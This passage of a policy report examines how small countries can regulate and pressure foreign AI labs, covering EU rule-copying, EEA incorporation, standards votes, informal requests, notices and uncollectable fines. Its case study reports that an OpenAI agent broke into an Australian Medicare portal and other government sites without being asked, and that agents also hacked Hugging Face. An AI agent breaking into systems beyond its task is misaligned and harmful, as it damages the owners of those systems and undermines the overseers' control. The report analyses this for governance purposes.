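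The survey's figures show the same limit. Twenty-five of the 97 sector provisions apply to AI providers, and only four call for an evaluation of the model itself. Three of these are Singaporean, one is British, and none is enforceable. Every enforceable sector provision concerns a system already running inside a supervised organisation.

South Korea, which is not a small country at about 52 million people, was the only one in the survey to have placed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models by its own choice. The law's maximum fine is ₩30 million, or about €21,000, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

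### Copying, referring and relying

When a country's existing law falls short, it can use another jurisdiction's. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists two ways EU rules spread besides the two forms of the Brussels effect described earlier: some EU laws apply directly to companies abroad, and states write EU rules into treaties and technical standards.

Copying a foreign rule gives a country the most control over the result. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how companies can create pressure to copy. Guatemalan companies that sell to Europe have to follow EU rules, which gives them a reason to lobby for the same rules at home so that their local competitors bear the same costs.

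Copying a law is harder than it looks because its provisions depend on other laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains a ban that many small countries might want, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. According to its preamble, the company behind a system is liable if it intended the system for that purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has no adequate safeguards. The preamble also lists possible safeguards, such as filters and training the model to refuse.

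But the part on child abuse material takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive and takes an exception from national criminal law. A country that copied only the new sentence would ban something it had not defined, so it would need to insert the definition from its own criminal code. If that code covers only photographs of real children, the country would have to amend it first.

A law can refer to a foreign text instead of repeating it. If it refers to the text as it stands on a given date, parliament keeps control, but the reference goes out of date. Including later amendments keeps the law current but lets a foreign legislature change domestic law, which some constitutions restrict. Liechtenstein has accepted this arrangement for a century under a 1923 treaty that applies Swiss customs law there, including later amendments.

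Hacker and colleagues point out that the AI Act uses outside documents in a similar way, by presuming that a company complies if it follows recognised technical standards. Referring to outside documents can suit a small country well, because a lab can then respond with paperwork it has already prepared for a larger country.

Medicines regulators use another method, called reliance, in which they accept a foreign regulator's assessment in place of their own. Singapore offers a shorter review for a medicine that at least two of its reference agencies, such as those of the United States and the EU, have already approved. The Caribbean Regulatory System, run by the region's public health agency, recommends medicines to small states based on approvals by stricter regulators. In both cases the local authority still decides whether to allow the medicine, but it avoids repeating years of analysis.

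Reliance works poorly for frontier AI because there are few official assessments to accept. The EU does not approve general-purpose models before companies release them, and no other regulator issues the equivalent of a drug approval. The available evidence comes from the labs' own reports and from tests by public institutes. Some of these institutes share their work through networks, which a later section discusses. A small country could require hospitals to obtain these reports and test results before buying a chatbot.

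Language is a further problem. A medicine approved in the United States works much the same way in Iceland, but a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Icelandic. Local testers would at least have to check for refusals in their own language.

### Joining a shared legal area

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together have about six million people, have gone further than any of these techniques allows. The European Economic Area (EEA) agreement includes them in the EU's single market on condition that they keep adopting the laws that govern it. The Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains that a joint committee of the three countries and the EU adds each law to the agreement by decision. The countries then put it into effect at home.

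Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway were still waiting for the AI Act more than two years after the EU adopted it. According to a Norwegian ministry memo of 12 November 2026, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the Act was not yet in the EEA agreement and no date had been set for putting it into Norwegian law. Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* reports the same for Liechtenstein. On 8 April 2026, 595 EU acts were awaiting incorporation, according to a progress report by the EEA Joint Committee (2026), although the committee had dealt with 388 in the previous six months or so.

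The EU's labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026. Because of the wait, they did not apply in Norway, Estep noted, though Norwegian firms had to follow them for systems used in the EU. The Norwegian government had planned to bring its own AI law into force in late summer 2026, but by August it hoped only to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on talks with the EU.

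Incorporation would give the three countries the backing of enforcement powers that they could not get by copying a statute. Inside the EU, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to examine it, fine the provider and, in urgent cases, keep the model off the market. The three countries would still have to agree who uses those powers on their behalf. For the EU's rules on crypto-assets, the European Commission proposed dividing the work as is already done in financial services, between the EU's supervisors and the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces the agreement in the three countries. A similar arrangement for AI would give Iceland, with about 400,000 people, an enforcer that OpenAI could not easily ignore.

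In return, the three give up much of their say over the content of the rules. Norway had no vote on the AI Act or its later changes, as *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) pointed out. Most small countries can't choose this route, because the agreement is open only to members of the EU and of the European Free Trade Association. Island states in the Pacific or the Caribbean would need a regional body willing to enforce common rules against foreign companies.

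### Voting on technical standards

Hacker and colleagues see technical standards as a way for deployer states to influence developers together. A standard might set out how to test a model or record its failures. Standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law or contract refers to them, as the AI Act does. Most standards bodies give each national member one vote, and Hacker and colleagues think countries that lack political weight also benefit because the discussions are technical.

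At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Every country's vote counts equally, so if 40 countries vote, eleven small ones can stop a standard that the other 29 support.

However, the vote comes only after working groups have spent years on the text, and many of their experts work for companies that can afford to send them. A country that sends no experts to the working groups can only accept or reject what others wrote. If it rejects the text, it may be left with no standard at all, and a lab is unlikely to object to that.

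Not every standards body gives each country one vote. CEN and CENELEC, which write the European standards for the AI Act, weight national votes by population when they adopt a standard. At the IEEE, an engineers' association that also sets standards, individuals and companies take part instead of countries.

Norway, which has a well-established standards organisation, struggled to use its place. *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Standards Norway raised the alarm about a consultation that would shape how Europe uses AI, and heard little from Norwegian technology firms. A poorer country of the same size would find it even harder. Deasey-Weinstein cites a UN finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. A small country would probably do better to choose one standard that matters to it,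 such as one for testing in minority languages, and pay one expert to attend its meetings for several years.

### Laws that nobody can enforce

Peru is the standard example of a country copying AI rules that it lacks the means to carry out. It has two AI laws that resemble the EU's and 17 further bills, according to CEPA, but analysts warn that it lacks the oversight to make them work. Schwab and colleagues found no duty in Peru to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Peru has about 34 million people, so its public administration is far larger than any small country's.

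Critics had expected this kind of trouble. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes their worry that European rules fit badly in poorer countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. Another problem is that few countries have followed the EU. CEPA found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Brazil's had not passed by the end of July 2026.

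Greenleaf names Chile as another country emulating the Act, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding Chilean law that covers general-purpose AI. Switzerland decided against an AI Act of its own and plans to adjust existing laws to fit the Council of Europe's AI convention. CEPA attributes such reluctance partly to the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before a product can go on sale. A small country that copied the Act now would be one of few to do so, and labs would not face the same demand from many places at once.

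EU members have also struggled to staff the system. Seven months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, there were still only the eight contact points mentioned earlier (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). By June 2026, four of the 21 members surveyed had a national AI law in force (Cullen International, *Status of national AI laws across Europe*, 2026).

Yet three of those four, Denmark, Finland and Slovenia, are small countries, so size was not the main obstacle. Reusing existing bodies seems to help. Cyprus, with about a million people, gave all the Act's national roles to its communications commissioner, and Finland divided them among existing agencies, including its medicines and energy authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the Act.

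In July 2026 the EU adopted the postponement mentioned earlier, days before the first duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the amending regulation, the EU postponed the duties because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Norway had already consulted the public on a draft based on the original Act, and in October it opened a second consultation on the changes.

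The effect on a country that had borrowed the duties for stand-alone systems would depend on the technique it had used.

| Technique | When the duties would start |
|---|---|
| Copying the 2024 text with its dates | 2 August 2026, unless parliament amends the copy |
| Referring to the Act as it stood in 2024 | 2 August 2026, unless parliament updates the reference |
| Referring to the Act as amended | 2 December 2027, with no local decision |
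| Relying on EU assessments | No separate date, but few assessments to accept before December 2027 |
| Joining the EEA | When the joint committee adds the Act and national law gives it effect |

The first two rows show the worst outcome. Firms in a country of two million would have to meet duties that no firm in Germany yet faced, without the standards that explain how to meet them. Some suppliers would probably leave. A copied law can avoid this by letting a minister set the starting date once the standards exist, though the minister might never do so.

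The postponement also left the rules that bind the labs unchanged. The EU enforces those rules centrally, which Hacker and colleagues call wise, partly because individual member states would struggle to recruit the staff. A small country outside the EU that copied the rules would have no one to enforce them against a lab such as OpenAI. It would do better to copy a single ban, such as the one on intimate images, and have it enforced by a regulator that already handles complaints about such material.

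## Asking without legal force

Sometimes no existing law clearly covers what a lab has done, and an official can only ask the company to explain itself and do better. Australia was more or less in that position in September 2026, when it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for example by searching the web and running programs. The government had ample grounds for complaint, but it was unclear whether it could impose a penalty.

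### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up total spending on treatments and medicines. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got past the public pages while researching medical spending and retrieved unpublished data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request, to reconstruct what happened next.

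The direct harm was small, because the portal held totals rather than patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was more worried that the agent had broken in without being asked.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, after it emerged that some of them had hacked into Hugging Face, an American AI company. Its security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

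Staff checked that inbox once a day, and nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend passed before the agency confirmed, on 15 September, that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. By then some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

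Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed OpenAI's breach of an Australian health department website on 24 September, Australian time, after a phone call with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). An inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

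OpenAI apologised five days later in a blog post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that its models had also accessed the sites of other federal and state bodies without authorisation, including Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). The company promised money for cyber defences and a local task force to handle its response (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

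Meanwhile, a parliamentary inquiry on AI had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who flew from the United States and testified in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon opened with another apology. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

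### What the pressure achieved

The government got an apology, a technical briefing, a senior executive answering questions in public, and several promises. At the hearing, Kwon described OpenAI's promises to notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly, check its agents' activity back to November 2025 for other breaches, and monitor new models more closely during training (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

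The dates don't support crediting Albanese's rebuke with all of this. OpenAI offered the briefing and the evidence in its first email, before any Australian official had complained. It announced a new framework for investigating and disclosing model misbehaviour the week before Albanese spoke to Altman. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that, by the time of the hearing, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over US$500,000 a day on the review. OpenAI would probably have done most of this whatever Australia said, because it had a worldwide problem and EU officials were also asking questions, which a later section covers.

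The rebuke more plausibly led to the steps OpenAI took only for Australia, which were the apology addressed to Australians, the local task force and Kwon's flight to Sydney. All three are separable in the sense used earlier, and they cost very little compared with what OpenAI was already spending on its review.

The pressure came too late to secure timely notice of the breach, and by early December it had not produced a penalty or a binding duty. Albanese had raised the possibility of criminal charges in September, but in November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Offences of this kind were usually written for a person who intends to get in without permission, but here the intruder was a program whose owner had not told it to break in.

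At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed. The government could put pressure on OpenAI only because OpenAI had told it about the breach. This is a weakness of asking without legal force, and a worse one for a country with fewer security staff than Australia.

This also means a government has to be careful about what it punishes. A lab that discloses a breach and gets a public scolding, a parliamentary hearing and talk of prosecution may decide to say nothing next time. Albanese reduced this risk by directing most of his criticism at the delay and the use of a generic email address, not the decision to disclose. Silence is also risky for a lab, because staff talk, and a lab that has warned 100 other organisations is unlikely to keep one more incident secret.

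### The rapid review and the planned regulator

In September the government commissioned a quick internal review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran with five other public bodies, including Services Australia itself. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but held back the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* contains both the findings and the recommendations.

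The reviewers called the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate, but described its engagement since then as constructive. They also criticised the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents worked for deliberate attacks but were not designed to recognise an event like this one. Officials were therefore slow to see that it raised questions of policy as well as security, which seems to account for most of the nine days.

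The part most useful to officials in other countries is about influencing foreign companies. The labs know far more than any government about what their models do, so the reviewers conclude that Australia has to rely on cooperation, backed by requirements to share information quickly. Their first recommendation is closer exchange with the labs, including staff secondments. The second is that the government should keep encouraging the labs to do research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage with frontier AI firms".

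This recommendation would presumably give Australia leverage because a lab with offices, staff and computers there would have something to lose, and officials could reach people they now have to ask to fly in. But the government would also come to depend on the lab. A government that has spent two years trying to bring in a lab will think hard before fining its owner, and Pearlman described the Australian government as keen to attract investment from the American companies even while it was investigating one of them. A country of 300,000 people mostly can't follow this recommendation.

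The third recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Accepting this commits the government to very little. But on the same day, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator to enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

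Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, and quickly notify the government when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to submit models to independent evaluation and publish their safety frameworks. The regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties, although the government had not said how large. Information Age expects the legislation in 2027.

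Of these duties, only incident notification is clearly separable. The leading labs may resist the security controls and evaluations less than the earlier analysis would suggest, because they already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test their models. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU already had a reporting duty in force.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, though neither statement is binding. A lab has reasons to like such a rule, because it would also apply to competitors and would set a deadline for reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner".

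A duty of this kind would have helped less with the Medicare breach than the anger over the delay suggests. The agent entered the portal 83 days before OpenAI sent its email, but OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. A strict reporting deadline would have removed only the other 29 or so. The rule on monitoring matters at least as much as the rule on reporting, and a foreign government would find the monitoring rule harder to check.

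The review also left open whether to change the criminal law. One option before the government is a "failure to prevent" offence, which some countries use against corporate bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company intended the wrong, and its only defence is that it had taken proper precautions. Such an offence would fit the Medicare breach much better than an ordinary hacking offence, but the government would still have difficulty collecting a fine from a company whose money is in California.

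### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canada had used the same method earlier in the year, after an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided against it because the account did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone. No Canadian law required them to report it.

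Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa, then said publicly that they had brought no substantial new measures. Within days OpenAI gave a much more specific answer. It wrote that it had loosened its criteria for going to the police and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also said it would set up a direct contact for Canadian police and get better at spotting banned users who open new accounts. Altman then spoke to Solomon and to David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, repeated the commitment on reporting threats, and agreed to apologise to the town.

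The apology came in a letter in April, and it is the only one of these commitments that the public can easily check. OpenAI knows how many threats it has reported since then and how many it has decided not to report, while the police know only part of this. Canada obtained a better threshold, but OpenAI alone sets it and can change it without asking.

The comparison with Australia is more awkward. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's top leadership had publicly accepted that the company had failed to tell a government something it knew. In August it recorded the Medicare breach and again told nobody for four weeks. I would not call this a broken promise, because the commitment to Canada covered users who threaten people, not agents that break into websites.

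The two cases are different enough that OpenAI may never have connected them. But voluntary promises tend to cover only the problem that prompted them, so an official should ask for a broader promise, such as one to report any incident that affects the country's residents or public systems.

### Making the request from a country of 300,000

On the per-person assumptions used earlier, a country of 300,000 would be worth about $1.1 million a year to a lab, so its government has to ask for things that cost the lab almost nothing, and it has to do most of the work itself. Much of what went wrong in Canberra is easy to avoid.

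The first step, before any incident, is to get the named contact suggested earlier. A ministry can write to each lab that serves the country and ask for the name and telephone number of somebody on the security team and somebody who deals with governments. It should give its own contacts in return. OpenAI sent a message about a breach of a national health system to a public tip-off address, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company now wanted to go through "all the right channels". A small government can tell the company which channels those are.

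Someone also has to monitor the address. Services Australia had a cyber security centre that worked around the clock, but its staff opened the inbox only once a day. Small countries have an advantage here, because two officials with a shared phone and a standing instruction to tell the minister the same day would easily have beaten Australia's nine days.

When an incident occurs or is suspected, the official should send the company a written request with a deadline for its answer. The request should ask what happened, when the company found out, which other systems in the country its agents reached, what evidence it will hand over, and what it has changed. The official should also ask for a technical briefing immediately. OpenAI offered one on 10 September, but Australian ministers were not confident that they understood the breach until officials held a briefing on 22 September. A country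 without the specialists to follow such a briefing could ask a friendly government to sit in.

A ministry can send a similar letter even if no incident has occurred. Anthropic had already searched its records for Australian government systems, and OpenAI was already going through about 50 petabytes of data, so looking for one more government's web addresses should add little work for either company. The letter can also quote what both labs told the Australian inquiry about mandatory reporting, and ask them to do voluntarily for this country what they said they would accept as law in Australia. That deals with the worry about precedent, because the labs have already conceded the point.

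The effect of a deadline with no legal force depends on what the official does if the lab misses it. The official might publish the letter and report that the lab didn't reply, pass the file to a larger regulator, or get the central bank to ask local banks whether their AI supplier replies to letters. It is better to choose one of these before writing to the lab, and to avoid hinting at penalties that don't exist, since the lab's lawyers will check.

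Publicity is much less reliable. Albanese was in New York at the same time as the world's press and a chief executive, and his story was new. The Straits Times called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The fifth such case, in a little-known country, may go unreported abroad. The prime minister of a small state can still speak at the General Assembly, and harm to identifiable people gets more foreign coverage than a leak of statistics. Going public is also hard to repeat, so it makes sense to wait until the lab has missed the deadline or sent an empty answer, as OpenAI's first answer to Canada seemed to be.

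A small country can copy only part of the parliamentary hearing. Altman would not appear even for Australia, so a country of 300,000 should not count on a chief executive appearing, and its parliament has no practical way to compel a witness who lives abroad. It can invite a policy manager to answer by video, or send written questions and print the replies in the official record. This could still help, because Kwon's promises are useful mainly for being on the record, where anyone can compare them with what OpenAI does next time.

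If the lab doesn't reply, the official can't force it to. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, by contrast, can compel companies to give written answers about online harms. The next section considers how effective such powers are against a company overseas.

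## Serving notices, fines and court orders on overseas companies

Unlike a letter, a formal notice is illegal to ignore. This helps a small country only if breaking its law has consequences for the company. The country has to claim jurisdiction over the foreign company, obtain a decision against it, and collect any money owed. Almost any country can do the first two, but most attempts fail at collection.

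### From a foreign service to a fine

A parliament claims jurisdiction over foreign services by writing a law that covers those with local users. One Australian standard for online services applies to a service "wherever it is provided from", to the extent that people in Australia use it. A small country can copy that clause, which reaches further than the Cayman data protection law. The Cayman law covers an overseas company only if the company seeks out residents.

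A broad clause doesn't help if the service falls outside the law's categories, as the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* shows. X Corp, which runs the social network X (formerly Twitter), argued that this standard, which eSafety had written for messaging and email services, could not also bind a social network. Justice Raper agreed in August 2026, so X has to follow only the separate code for social media. eSafety had worded the standard to override the codes so that companies couldn't pick the easier rule. A company whose chatbot lets users share posts with each other could make the same argument. A small country can avoid this problem by writing one category for any online service that local people use.

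A regulator usually has to notify the company of the case and give it time to reply before it can obtain a decision. This can be difficult abroad, because the main treaty on delivering court papers covers only civil and commercial matters, and regulators may have to go through a consulate instead. If the company doesn't reply, the regulator will probably win, since nobody argues the other side.

A state can easily collect a fine from a company that has money in a bank account in the country. Otherwise the state needs help from a court where the company keeps its money, and courts generally refuse to enforce another state's public penalties. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The rule extends to taxes and regulatory fines. Judges do not want to act as another government's police, or to decide which foreign governments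 deserve their help. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a statute that lets its courts recognise many foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and penalties.

Governments can agree on exceptions. Australia and New Zealand enforce many of each other's civil penalties under an agreement signed in 2008. New Zealand could therefore pursue a lab's money in Australia if the lab itself held any there. Few small countries have such an agreement with a neighbour, let alone with the United States.

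The rule against enforcing foreign penalties does not cover compensation that a company owes to private people. Suppose, in the earlier example where complying costs the lab $2 million, local users win $5 million in compensation and have a 50% chance of collecting it in California. The lab's expected cost is $2.5 million, compared with $1 million for the fine, so it would comply even with no risk of a block.

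Users seeking compensation face other obstacles, and 50% may be too high. They have to prove a loss, and the lab's terms of service may require disputes to go to arbitration or a California court. An American judge can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court had no proper jurisdiction over the company, if the trial was unfair, or if the result conflicts with American policy. That policy includes protecting free speech, so a judgment over leaked personal data would probably be easier to enforce in the US than one over something a chatbot wrote.

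### What puts a company within reach

Whether a country can collect depends mostly on what the company has inside it:

- A local subsidiary can receive papers and pay fines. The law usually treats it as separate from its parent, so the statute should make it answerable for the parent's service.
- Assets such as a bank balance, an office or a data centre give a court something to freeze or sell.
- Local staff can answer questions and accept documents. Some countries also hold them personally responsible, which gives the company a reason to employ nobody there.
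- Payment flows are sums that local customers owe the company. A court can order a customer to pay the state instead.
- A required local representative, like the one in the Cayman law, gives officials someone to serve. The duty works only if something happens to a company that names nobody.

The lab in the hypothetical country of five million has no subsidiary, office or staff there. Its $18 million in subscriptions passes through card networks and app stores that settle abroad. Banks, hospitals and ministries pay it another $10 million a year (about $830,000 a month). A court could redirect those payments, but the lab would probably stop serving the customers soon after the first unpaid invoice. The state might collect two months' worth, about $1.7 million, towards its $10 million fine, and its own hospitals would lose the service. This is why the model's estimate of the country's chance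 of collecting was so low.

A government can also cut off the payments without trying to seize them. Norway forbids its banks from handling payments to gambling companies without a Norwegian licence. A similar rule for a lab would stop card subscriptions but leave the free version running. This would be milder than blocking the service, but less effective because most users pay nothing.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

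Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has none of these links with the European Union. It copied photographs from websites without asking the people in them and sells searches of the resulting database mainly to law enforcement. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), the company says it has collected more than 60 billion images.

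Regulators in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK fined Clearview a total of roughly €100 million, which it had not paid as of October 2025, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Clearview appealed only the British fine.

Greece fined Clearview €20 million in July 2022 but had trouble even delivering the decision. It sent the papers through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, where the company lists its legal address. No representative came to receive them, according to a September 2024 consular document quoted in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Clearview had never appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

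The Greek data protection authority told Solomon that it could not register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Two of its officials said they had never expected to collect the fine. They had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

Larger and repeated fines against Clearview did not help. Fortune (2024) reported that France added a second fine in May 2023, and that the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in September 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Jack Mulcaire, Clearview's chief legal officer, called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" in a statement to Biometric Update. He argued that the company does not fall under the GDPR because it has no office or customers in the EU. The regulators rejected that argument, but Clearview did not need to win it to leave the fines unpaid.

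The Dutch authority then turned to people it could reach, warning Dutch organisations that they risked large penalties for using Clearview and beginning to investigate whether the company's directors were personally liable. In Austria the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, and Reuters noted that executives could face jail. Executives who travel to Europe on business may worry more about jail than about the company's fines, but the same threat from a country they never visit would matter little to them.

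A frontier lab is easier to influence than Clearview because it wants customers in the places that regulate it. Experts told Solomon that the EU had succeeded with Google, Amazon and Meta, all of which have an established presence there. A foreign lab in a small country falls between these cases because it has thousands of users there but no assets.

### Questions that companies must answer

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has had more success with a smaller demand, that overseas companies answer questions. The government's Basic Online Safety Expectations describe how a safe service should operate. For generative AI, they include assessing safety risks during design and, as far as is practicable, keeping unlawful material out of the training data (Gordon and Levitan, 2025, *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*). Falling short of the Expectations isn't against the law,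 but a company must answer if eSafety sends it a notice asking how it meets them.

In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four companies that run companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or a romantic partner. The companies were Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai and Chub AI. eSafety warned that they could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they failed to comply.

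All four answered, and eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* shows how much a regulator can learn through notices about a company it can't inspect. None of the four had robust age checks. Nomi and Chub AI employed nobody dedicated to trust and safety, and neither had tested all its models for dangerous behaviour. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who wrote about self-harm to sources of help. These findings apply to each company as a whole, not only to its Australian service. A country may therefore be able to learn how a lab tests its models even if it has no hope of changing those tests.

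The companies responded in different ways. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. It also removed open-ended chat for under-18s everywhere, but Australia was probably not the main cause. The company announced that step on 29 October 2025, less than two weeks after the date of the notices, and it was already facing lawsuits in the United States. One came from a mother who alleged in 2024 that a chatbot had led her son to die by suicide.

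Chub AI blocked Australian users. Chai stopped offering free chats and Nomi promised more age checks, according to eSafety, which does not specify whether either change applies outside Australia. eSafety counted Chub AI's exit as a positive development, along with the changes at Chai and Nomi. That makes sense because only 0.4% of Australian children had ever used Chub AI. But an official trying to make ChatGPT safer for schools would have failed if it blocked the country's users instead.

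### The Age-Restricted Material Codes and "nudify" services

Since 9 March 2026, Australia's binding Age-Restricted Material Codes have required companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, and either to check users' ages or to stop generating sexually explicit material. Technology industry associations drafted the codes on eSafety's instructions, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. Companies therefore can't easily call them impractical. A country of two million could adopt the same requirements and tell a lab that its own industry wrote them.

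eSafety enforces the codes in stages. It contacts the company, then issues a formal direction to comply, and a company that breaches the direction risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The first company to receive a direction ran a "nudify" service, which turns photographs of real people into fake sexual images. Australians were visiting it nearly 40,000 times a month in March 2026. The provider, based in Argentina, did not reply when eSafety first wrote to it (eSafety, 2026). The direction gave it 14 days to protect children. What appears to be the same service then blocked Australian users, as did two linked services. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reports that all three will stay offline there until they have age checks.

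A fine probably had little to do with it, because Australia would have struggled to collect one in Argentina. The regulator had also threatened to order search engines to stop listing the site, which it could do without Argentina's help.

An earlier case ended similarly, without a direction. In September 2025 eSafety gave an official warning to a British company whose three nudify services had been used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company withdrew all three from Australia. They later returned under a new owner with mandatory age checks.

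Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, changed its terms worldwide after eSafety warned it that Australians were using some of those models to make child sexual exploitation material. eSafety reported that the new terms require every account holder to take steps to prevent such misuse of the models they upload, and require Hugging Face to act when it learns of a breach. A company can rewrite its terms for everyone as easily as for one country. The effect of the change depends on how many models Hugging Face removes, which the announcement did not cover.

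| Company | What eSafety did | What the company did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Compulsory questions | Age checks in Australia; no open-ended chat for under-18s anywhere | Local and worldwide change |
| Chai | Compulsory questions | Ended free chats and improved user reporting | Change, extent unclear |
| Nomi | Compulsory questions | Promised more age checks and better detection | Promise |
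| Chub AI | Compulsory questions | Blocked Australian users | Exit |
| British nudify provider | Official warning | Withdrew; services returned under a new owner with age checks | Exit, then change |
| Argentine nudify provider | Letter, then direction to comply | Ignored the letter, then apparently blocked Australian users | Silence, then exit |
| Another nudify provider | Direction to comply | Promised to comply within three weeks | Promise |
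| Hugging Face | Warnings | Changed its terms for all account holders | Worldwide change |

The evidence comes almost entirely from announcements by eSafety, which has reason to describe its own actions as successful. None of the companies is a frontier lab. They are smaller, some sell a product that few people would defend in public, and Australia's 27 million people are a useful market to them. Character.AI had nearly 160,000 monthly users there in mid-2025. At the same rate, a country of five million would have about 30,000 users, and the company might find it easier to leave than to build an age check.

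### Two cases against X Corp

X Corp fought eSafety for more than three years over questions about child sexual exploitation on Twitter. eSafety sent Twitter the 31 questions in February 2023. Three weeks later Twitter merged into X Corp, whose report left five questions unanswered and others only partly answered. X Corp supplied the missing information on 5 May, 37 days late.

eSafety fined the company A$610,500 that October, according to Cosoleto, in *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses court challenge*. X Corp argued that it had no duty to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. It lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, as eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* recounts. In May 2026 it admitted the breach and agreed to pay A$650,000 and A$100,000 in costs, which the court approved in the Federal Court of Australia's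 *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026).

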